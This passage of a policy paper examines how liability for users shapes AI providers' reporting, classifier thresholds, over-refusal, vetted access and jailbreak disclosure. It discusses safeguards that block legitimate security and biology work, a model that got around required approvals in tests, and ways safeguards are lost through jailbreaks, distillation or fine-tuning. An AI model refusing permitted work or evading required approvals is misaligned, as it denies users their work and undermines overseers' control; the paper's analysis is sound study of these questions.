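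OpenAI has since described a more flexible policy. In April 2026, the company said it still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but a user doesn't have to mention a target, a method and a time (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Trained staff review conversations that software has flagged, and consult experts on mental health and behavior about difficult cases.

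OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September 2026. By comparison, governments sent it only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year. OpenAI hasn't said which countries the referrals went to, how many led to an arrest, or how the total compares with earlier quarters, so the total isn't enough to judge whether the policy works or goes too far.

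OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news stories in support. In one, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. He was released with an electronic bracelet on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

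The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it isn't, a man lost almost two months of freedom over a conversation. The complaint about the missing replies matters either way, because the same sentence can mean different things in a role-playing game and in a request for advice. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing the number of referrals by country.

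### How many reports would be right?

Suppose a provider has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning serious violence this year. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 other users. It flags 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 flags are correct, and sending them all to the police would be useless.

Human review would make the reports much more accurate. If reading each conversation takes ten minutes, about ten full-time employees could review all the flags in a year. Suppose they refer 80% of the dangerous people and 1% of the harmless ones to the police. The police would receive 72 correct reports and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about 1 in 15 would be correct.

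The result also depends heavily on the number of dangerous users, which nobody knows. The second column below uses 10,000, which might be right if the provider looked for domestic violence and other assaults as well as mass shootings.

| | 100 dangerous users | 10,000 dangerous users |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users flagged by the detector | 90 | 9,000 |
| Harmless users flagged by the detector | 100,000 | 100,000 |
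| Dangerous users reported after review | 72 | 7,200 |
| Harmless users reported after review | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that are right | 7% | 88% |

A base rate 100 times higher makes a poor system good. That conclusion is somewhat optimistic, because threats of ordinary violence are also harder to tell apart from anger and exaggeration, so the detector and the reviewers would probably make more mistakes.

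In the first case, the reviewers missed 18 dangerous people whom the detector had found. Any of them could carry out an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge and expose the provider to lawsuits, while a harmless person reported to the police would be unlikely to win anything in court. A provider worried about liability would tell its reviewers to report more people. Suppose they now refer 95% of the dangerous people and 5% of the harmless ones. The police would learn about roughly 14 more dangerous people and 4,000 more harmless ones.

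The extra reports might still be worth it. If police spent ten hours on each one, the work would take about 40,000 hours, and many people would accept that to prevent even one school shooting. But the reports also hurt harmless users, who sometimes face an armed visit or weeks in custody. And the police may not have 40,000 hours. If they can only look into 500 reports and have no way to rank them, they would find about 34 dangerous people under the stricter policy and about 8 under the looser one. This is the same as Takáts's result, with reviewers in the bank's role.

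### Does a duty to report punish companies for looking?

OpenAI faces the Tumbler Ridge suits partly because it found Van Rootselaar's account and suspended it without telling the authorities. A provider that never examined its users' conversations would not have known there was anything to report. As in the Prodigy case, holding a company liable for what it knows gives it a reason to learn less about its users.

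Takáts's model doesn't have this problem, because officials fine a bank for a launderer it missed whether or not the bank was monitoring. Suppose they fined it only if it had monitored the transfer and decided not to report it. A bank that didn't look would then never pay a fine, while one that looked would pay $20 per transfer and still risk a fine for a wrong decision. The bank would stop looking, and raising the fine would only give it more reason not to look.

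US banks can't avoid their reporting duty by not looking for suspicious activity, since they must have monitoring programs and must report what they have "reason to suspect". By contrast, companies must report child abuse material only once they become aware of it, partly because a legally required search might count as a government search. In theory, this gives companies a reason to avoid looking.

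Many companies look anyway, for their own reasons, such as protecting their reputation and keeping offenders off their services. Companies sent 21.2 million reports in 2025, and OpenAI released a free-standing detector in November 2026, described in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. But effort may be very uneven. According to NCMEC, more than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any in 2025, and five accounted for more than three quarters of the total. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and the largest companies have the most users, so these figures don't show how many companies deliberately didn't look.

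Companies are probably more tempted to avoid looking for signs of violence than for abuse images. A company that finds a known image meets its duty by reporting it, but if it finds a disturbing conversation, it has to decide whether the danger is real and may later have to defend that decision to a jury that knows what happened next.

A large provider can hardly stop monitoring, because it also needs to catch fraud and attempts to misuse its models, so it is more likely to report too many people. A small provider could keep no logs and not read what users write. This would give more privacy to the many users who want it for good reasons, but also to anyone planning an attack.

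## What user policing does to safeguards against dangerous uses

AI providers were trying to stop dangerous uses of their models before any government told them to police their users. Their safeguards mostly screen the content of requests, whereas government restrictions often depend on who the user is. But penalties for serving prohibited users can also change these safeguards, because a provider that fears punishment may tighten all its checks.

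| Safeguard | How it works | What liability for users may change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model learns during training to decline certain requests | The provider trains it to decline more topics, for everyone |
| Safety classifiers | Smaller AI systems check requests and answers, and block those they judge dangerous | The provider blocks at a lower level of suspicion |
| Account monitoring | Software and staff look for patterns of misuse in stored conversations | The provider keeps more records, or fewer if it pays only for violations it knows about |
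| Tiered access | Users who pass stronger checks get more capable or less restricted models | The provider demands more proof, or turns away applicants who cost too much to check |

A provider can loosen a classifier for a single account, but a trained refusal is part of the model itself. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a separate version of GPT-5.4 that the company trained to refuse less, for use by security professionals.

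Monitoring can catch a project that someone has split into innocent-looking requests, but only if the provider keeps records of those requests. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect such attacks.

### Setting a classifier's threshold

A classifier in effect scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the provider blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and can choose between two thresholds.

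| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,999 | 49,995 |

The stricter threshold stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more legitimate ones, or about 4,444 for each extra harmful request stopped. If a wrongful block costs a user $2 in lost time, the stricter threshold is worth it only when a harmful request would do more than about $8,900 of damage on average. That might be true of requests for help attacking a power grid, but probably not of requests for help cheating on an essay.

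If the provider itself loses only two cents of goodwill when it wrongly blocks a request, it will choose the stricter threshold once the expected penalty for missing a harmful request exceeds $89. As in the cutoff model, the provider is too cautious because its users bear most of the cost.

Providers can reduce that cost by sending a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. If the weaker model's answer is nearly as good, a mistaken flag might cost the user 20 cents instead of $2, and the stricter threshold would be worth it for harms above about $890.

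They can also build a more accurate classifier, which can catch more harmful requests without blocking more legitimate ones. Fable 5's classifiers work in two stages, according to SC Media. The first stage looks for signs of misuse in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. The second examines only the traffic the first flagged. If the first stage wrongly flags 5% of legitimate requests and the second clears 90% of those, the system blocks only 0.5% of legitimate requests. But a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it, so stages that catch 99% and 95% would together catch about 94%.

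A new classifier takes weeks or months to build, while a provider can lower an existing classifier's threshold the same day. A provider under sudden legal pressure is therefore more likely to lower the threshold than to build a better classifier.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards. Someone who tricks the classifier slightly will probably reach only the harmless requests inside the margin, and would need a much better trick to reach the dangerous ones.

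The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all requests at launch. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a narrower classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It also explains why biology is hard to classify. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

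Anthropic chose this margin before the government's order of June 12, so liability for users cannot explain it. The stricter classifier that followed is better evidence of what government pressure does. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the technique had only given access to routine defensive work within the safety margin. If that is right, the new classifier interrupted programmers more often and added very little security.

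Anthropic later relaxed its rules. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version of the model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but is still not allowed to write code to exploit them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report.

### Measurements of over-refusal

The best measurements from 2025 suggest that a narrow classifier can be quite accurate. In a paper on "constitutional classifiers", Anthropic researchers tested an earlier Claude model with thousands of artificial jailbreak attempts, most of which sought help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers cut the attempts' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 requests in a million, and computing costs by about 24%.

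OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal that Justin Cui and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, was less encouraging. They tested 32 models on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. Those models are now old, and most relied on trained refusals instead of separate classifiers.

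For 2026, the most detailed figures come from Anthropic itself.

| Change to the safeguards | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Launch of Fable 5, June 9 | Classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| New cybersecurity classifier, June 30 | More flags on harmless coding work, with no figure given |
| Retrained biology classifier, August 7 | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
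| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of its coding tool |

None of these figures is a false positive rate, meaning the share of legitimate requests that Anthropic blocked. Part of the 60% fall came from allowing requests that the classifier was previously designed to block, rather than from better accuracy. Anthropic said that even after the change, Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of its less capable model Opus 5.

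Rates per session also differ from rates per request. If a session contains 20 requests and each has the same chance of triggering a classifier, a rate of 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests. The average can also hide large differences between users. If one session in 20 belonged to a security specialist and all of those sessions triggered a classifier, the rate would be 5% even if no other users were affected.

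### Defenders and researchers who lose access

Security specialists are the most likely to notice these safeguards because defending a system often requires the same steps as attacking it. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the two most dangerous categories and allow harmless work such as debugging. They also block a large fraction of the low-risk category in between.

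If a hospital hires someone to test its network, Fable 5 should help the tester fix a known flaw. It might refuse to scan the hospital's public systems, which is low-risk work inside the safety margin. It should refuse to write code that breaks into the patient database, even though the hospital has asked for that test. Anthropic says context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one, and that it will block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

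Biologists lost more, because even after the August update, Fable 5 sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. This made Fable 5 unusable for professional research and drug development.

Fable 5 also had safeguards against requests about developing advanced language models, and Anthropic at first didn't tell users when these applied. Someone studying AI safety could have received a worse answer without knowing why. After criticism, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

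These losses are partial, because the affected users still get an answer from a weaker model and some can have the restrictions lifted. A researcher who writes for the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) ran into Claude's blocks one morning and passed Anthropic's verification that afternoon. Anthropic also argues that the bottleneck in cybersecurity is now verifying and patching all the flaws that AI finds, rather than finding them. Since Fable 5 can help with patching, blocking the search for new flaws may hurt defenders less than it seems.

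Liability for users would probably make the losses larger, because it would give providers a reason to widen the margin.

### Users who move to other models

Users who are refused may turn to an open-weight model or a foreign provider. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-weight models are becoming better substitutes because a weaker model can often catch up by using more computation on each question. For example, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating more text before it answered. A malicious user might therefore find it easier to use an open-weight model than to jailbreak a commercial one.

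Whether this makes misuse more common depends on how good the substitute is and how well the original provider's safeguards worked. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 90% of them, so 100 succeed. The provider then introduces identity checks, and 200 of the 1,000 leave for an open-weight model that never refuses. Of the 800 who stay, 80 succeed.

| Share of the 200 whom the open-weight model can help | Total who succeed |
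|---|---|
| 0% | 80 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 30% | 140 |

If safeguards stop a share d of wrongdoers and the substitute can help a share q, driving wrongdoers away increases misuse when q is greater than 1 − d. Driving people away can therefore do more harm when the safeguards are better. With safeguards that stopped 99% of wrongdoers, misuse would rise if the substitute could help more than 1 in 100 of them.

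For the tasks in the Amazon report, q was close to 100%, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do them all. For tasks so hard that only Mythos 5 can do them, q may be close to zero, and driving attackers away would be purely beneficial until other models could do them too. Legitimate users who leave do no harm elsewhere, but they lose access to the better model.

Stricter safeguards inside a model do not restrict users who switch to an open-weight one. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of controlling AI models while people use them, and found that the technology needed for 15 is already in commercial use. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. People can remove a model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further) on their own data. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, though a second person checked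 seven of them and agreed on five.

Foreign companies can also keep using an American provider through subsidiaries in other countries. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google supplied services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which US law allowed. It compares this to spyware companies setting up subsidiaries in new countries to escape export controls. The Council wants stricter ownership checks at every level of the reseller chain, but warns that rules binding only American companies will achieve little if Chinese laboratories can supply what those companies withhold.

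Distillation makes that more likely, because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to distill Claude. Checks that added $50 to the cost of each account would have raised the total by about $1.25 million, which might deter a small laboratory but probably not Alibaba.

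This evidence shows that users could move and that some companies have reasons to, but not how many have moved because of identity checks or stricter safeguards.

### Fewer disclosed weaknesses

Companies and outside researchers make models safer by looking for jailbreaks and reporting them. The Amazon report was the kind of warning that safety advocates want, and the government responded with an order that took the model off the market. Other companies may conclude that keeping such findings quiet is safer.

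Suppose a provider would gain $1 million from reporting a jailbreak, because outside experts would help fix it. If reporting also raised the chance of a $200 million shutdown by two percentage points, the expected cost would be $4 million. The provider would do better to fix the problem quietly, and other companies with the same weakness would never hear about it.

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it publicly invited researchers to submit jailbreaks through the reporting service HackerOne and promised to notify the government of significant ones. This is weak evidence against the fear, since Anthropic was trying to reassure the officials who had shut down its model. A company that had never attracted the government's attention might choose differently.

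Anthropic also proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers could learn about it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a zero regardless of its other scores. The Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored zero, because weaker models could do the same tasks.

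A shared scale for rating jailbreaks could make disclosure safer by helping officials see which reports they can ignore. But Anthropic drafted this scale with industry partners, and officials may not want to rely on a company's grading of its own product. The scale could also discourage publication. A public jailbreak gets the full score for how easily attackers could learn about it, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero on that measure. If officials issued orders based on the total score, a provider would have a reason to ask researchers not to publish. Researchers also have their own reasons to stay quiet if the law does not protect good-faith testing.

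### Effort that goes to the wrong place

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding people for the part of their job that is easy to measure can lead them to neglect the rest. A regulator can count how many users showed a passport much more easily than it can tell how well a model would resist a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet. A provider fined for failing to check passports might therefore move engineers from preventing jailbreaks to checking identities.

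Such engineers are scarce. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. After the order, it trained a new classifier against a jailbreak that it considered minor. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a more serious problem, in a short period of testing. Nothing suggests that Anthropic stopped working on the universal jailbreak, but staff could not spend the same hours on both.

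The example also shows that regulators can measure more than whether providers check users' passports, since government researchers tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards directly. If penalties depended on such tests, providers would have a reason to improve the safeguards themselves.

Identity checks also don't stop a model from misbehaving when its user has done nothing wrong, such as when a verified tester asks it to examine one server and it attacks another. Anthropic found in tests that the model underlying Fable 5.1 could still sometimes get around the approvals it needed before acting. Providers have to reduce that risk through training, testing and limits on what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, for instance, describes a model trained to stay within the scope that a researcher sets.

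Vetting users can even worsen this problem, because vetted users get models with fewer restrictions. A classifier that blocks code for breaking into systems might stop an attack by the model as well as one by its user, so a provider that turns it off for a trusted tester removes both protections.

### What liability could pay for

The market can also push providers towards weak safeguards. Customers complain when a classifier interrupts their work, but most of the people an attacker might hurt are not customers and have no similar way to complain. Anthropic may have been right to loosen the restrictions in Fable 5.1, but it presented the release as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards.

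Safeguards also cost money, so a competitor without them can charge less. Early classifiers, for example, raised computing costs by 24%. Liability that applied to every provider would remove this price advantage. Anthropic has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

Anthropic built Fable 5's large safety margin without gatekeeper liability, which shows that at least one company will adopt strict safeguards voluntarily. This is little evidence of how companies that have less to lose or care less about safety would act. The case for liability is also much stronger when the penalty is for inadequate safeguards, which gives a provider a reason to build a better classifier, than when it is for serving a foreign national, which only gives the provider a reason to check users' nationality.

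Identity checks can still support safeguards by letting a provider relax those safeguards for trusted users. Suppose a working exploit is worth $100 to a legitimate tester but would do $100,000 of damage if a malicious user got it. Answering a request is worthwhile if the chance of misuse is below 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 100 requests from the general public is malicious, but only 1 in 10,000 from verified security firms is, the provider should refuse the public's requests and answer the firms'. Without identity checks, it would have to refuse the honest firms too.

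### Vetted access in practice

Anthropic first tried this on a small scale. In April 2026 it gave its Mythos Preview model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. More than 40 other organizations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June it announced that about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries would join.

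OpenAI admitted more people from the start. It launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April. Individuals could verify their identity automatically to get fewer refusals from OpenAI's ordinary models, but only vetted security companies, organizations and researchers could use the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI said it wanted objective criteria because a company should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach.

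The two have since become more alike. OpenAI's later programme, Daybreak, has a "Blue" level for defensive work such as analyzing malware and a "Red" level for approved partners doing vulnerability research, according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*. In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its programme for verified security professionals with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

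| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users per organization | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

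To get Defense Access, an individual must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may also have to take a selfie. An organization must also protect its accounts, because an attacker could gain more by stealing a vetted account than an ordinary one. For example, it must use multi-factor authentication, and at least every seven days it must replace the keys its software uses to reach the model.

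Red Team Access requires organizations to show evidence of their work. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a document from a recent job.

These requirements exclude some honest people:

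- Independent researchers cannot get Red Team Access however skilled they are, so someone who finds flaws alone for rewards can confirm a vulnerability but cannot use the programme to develop an exploit.
- A new testing firm may have to wait a year, or hire a second certified tester.
- People on Anthropic's free plan cannot apply at all, and neither can individuals without a government photo ID.
- A security company cannot yet offer customers a product that lets them give instructions to the less restricted model directly.

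Confidential work can also be a problem, because Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data. OpenAI has warned that customers who want it to store nothing may not get access to its permissive models.

Much of this is reasonable. Evidence of a person's work shows their purpose much better than a passport does, and deciding on an individual researcher within two days is the opposite of de-risking. But the companies don't say in their descriptions of these programmes how many honest applicants they reject or how many vetted users misuse their access, so it is hard to know whether the requirements are too strict or too loose.

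Biologists have had to wait longer. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. About five months later, by November 2026, life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a separate verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic can also help defenders without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's code and returns the flaws it finds with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask the model for anything else, so Anthropic needs to know much less about them. A hospital's IT department could fix its software this way without proving that it employs certified testers. A professional tester would gain less, because the job often includes showing that an attack works.

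## When a company's refusal is really the government's act

On April 8, 2026, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a man whose former girlfriend accused him of using it to stalk and threaten her. She sued the next day. On April 13, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The man was already locked out, but the order changed his legal position. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) explains that OpenAI could drop him without raising any constitutional issue, but a court order requiring it to do so may violate his freedom of speech, especially since he was not a party to the case and nobody heard his side.

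The US Constitution restricts government officials. The First Amendment limits their power to suppress speech, the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches, and due process usually entitles people to notice and a hearing before officials take away their liberty or property. A private company owes its users only what its contract and ordinary laws, such as those against discrimination, require, though it may choose to offer an appeal. The woman's lawyers say OpenAI had banned the man's account once before, upheld the ban on appeal, and then restored the account the next day with an apology. Foreigners outside the United States usually have no constitutional rights to invoke against officials or companies, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020.

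### Private searches and government searches

The main test for when a company searches on the government's behalf comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railroads to take blood and urine from crews after major accidents and allowed them to test employees who broke certain safety rules. The Court held that a railroad running the required tests acted as the government's agent. It reached the same conclusion about the optional tests, because the government had overridden conflicting state laws and union agreements, claimed a right to the results, and barred railroads from bargaining away their authority to test.

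The unions still lost, because the Court found the tests reasonable even without a warrant or suspicion of a particular employee. The tests were meant to prevent accidents in a closely regulated industry. In 2001 the Court refused to extend that reasoning to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. A law that made AI providers scan conversations and report crimes would resemble the hospital's policy more than the railroads' tests.

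In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, applied the Fourth Amendment to online scanning. AOL's filter had recognized one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email as child sexual abuse material. AOL reported the email to NCMEC's CyberTipline, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images. The court treated AOL's scan as a private search. But it held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, because Congress had given it police functions and legal powers that no private citizen has. It also held that NCMEC had searched further than AOL did. Ackerman's conviction survived a second appeal in 2020 because the investigators had acted in good faith.

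If Congress required companies to scan for abuse material, rather than only to report what they find, each scan would probably count as a government search under *Skinner*. Defendants could then ask courts to exclude the evidence, which might let some offenders go free.

Banks avoid this problem because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for the records their bank keeps about them. Courts have been less willing to apply that rule to newer technology. A federal appeals court protected stored emails in 2010, and the Supreme Court protected phone location records in 2018. A conversation with a chatbot is more like an email than a bank record, so a law requiring providers to check users' passports would be easier to defend than one requiring them to read what users write.

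### Requests, threats and proof

Officials can also influence a company without passing a law, a practice Americans call jawboning. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to distributors about books it considered unfit for young people. It had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, but its letters mentioned prosecution, and police officers visited one distributor to ask what it had done about the books. The distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though it was informal.

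In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of threatening insurers to make them stop doing business with the group. She had allegedly told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cooperated. A unanimous Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. But in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

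*Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) shows that lower courts had treated such cases differently. Some asked whether an official meant to suppress speech through pressure, while others asked whether the pressure left the company any real choice. In a 1991 case, a Justice Department commission had sent a letter telling 7-Eleven and other retailers that a witness had named them as sellers of pornography. Many stopped selling *Playboy* and *Penthouse*, and some allegedly also removed *Cosmopolitan* for a time. The court found no violation because the letter did not threaten prosecution.

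Lakier argues that *Vullo* rejects this approach. On her reading, officials may never deliberately use threats or promised benefits to suppress speech, even if the company could have resisted. Her reading fits how companies behave better, since the cutoff model predicts that they will give in to quite small threats over customers who earn them little. But she accepts that lower courts may read *Vullo* more narrowly, because it did not expressly reject their earlier decisions. Two First Amendment experts thought *Vullo* gave AI companies a strong legal position when officials objected to chatbots' answers about the president, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*.

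Users have a harder time bringing these cases than companies do. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether the pressure was unlawful, because they could not show that officials had caused particular removals or would probably cause more. The platforms had also removed posts under their own policies.

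Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts a month under its own rules. An official then asks it to be stricter, and it bans 1,500 the next month. If nothing else has changed, the request caused 500 of those bans. But if nobody can tell which 500, each banned user can show only a one-in-three chance that the request caused their ban, so none of them can prove that it probably did. FIRE, a free speech group, wants federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about content moderation, which would at least reveal the request.

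### A statute, a request and a company's own policy

| Why the provider acts | If it searches conversations | If it refuses a user |
|---|---|---|
| A statute requires it to screen users | Probably a government search, which has to be reasonable | The user can challenge the statute |
| An official asks, without legal power to insist | Usually a private search, unless the government is as closely involved as in *Skinner* | The official breaks the law by using threats to suppress speech, but the user has to link the refusal to them |
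| It follows its own policy | A private search | The user has no constitutional claim |

A statute gives users something definite to challenge, but they may still lose. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that made pornography sites verify visitors' ages, although it accepted that the law burdened adults' speech. A similar requirement for some chatbots might also be upheld.

Over-compliance makes even the first situation difficult. Suppose a statute bars people on a sanctions list, and a provider closes the account of everyone who shares a name with one of them. The government can say it never asked for those extra closures, and the provider can say the Constitution does not bind it. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York was not responsible when private nursing homes moved patients to cheaper care under a public program, because the decisions rested on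 the judgment of private doctors. By the same reasoning, the more discretion a law leaves to providers, the harder it is to hold the government responsible for their mistakes. Someone a provider excludes by mistake may therefore have a weaker constitutional claim than someone the statute targets.

Some arrangements don't fit a single row of the table. For example, Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for its least restricted cybersecurity tier. If officials could in effect veto applications, a rejected applicant could argue that the government had made the decision, but would first need to find out what the officials had said.

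### Review before release

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the order on Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials.

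By its terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials broke its terms. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to advance innovation while strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. There is a real case for such a review. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, officials could use the 30 days to get the worst ones repaired.

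Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, and that the order doesn't limit how long those partners may be the only users. The order also doesn't define "trusted partner." The article argues that leading AI companies might welcome such a system because it could protect them from smaller competitors with less influence in Washington.

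The first big test came in late June, before the framework was ready, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on June 26 (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a general launch.

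OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation (Fortune, 2026). But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it complained that the process kept its best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners, and said the process should not become "the long-term default".

A customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 could overcome the obstacle in *Murthy* more easily than most plaintiffs. OpenAI said publicly that it limited access at the government's request, and Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Coercion would be harder to prove. Nobody has published a threat against OpenAI, although the request came while Commerce's order still kept Fable 5 off the market, and OpenAI almost certainly knew about that order. The customer would also have to persuade a court that the officials had restricted speech, even though their stated concern was security.

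*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the review is voluntary "in name only". The center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to set the rules and courts to review each decision. It warns that without public criteria, an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party. It gives no evidence that this has happened.

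It also claims that the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests. Anthropic's case only partly supports this. HSF Kramer says that Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and cooperated on reducing the risks, so Commerce was not punishing it for refusing a review. If David Sacks's account is right, though, Anthropic refused a later request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the order followed. Other companies could reasonably conclude that refusing is risky.

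The White House said it had met its August 1 deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 3, five senators wrote to ask, among other things, how a company could challenge a restriction (Spencer Fane, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*). The text was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In September, six companies signed commitments on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

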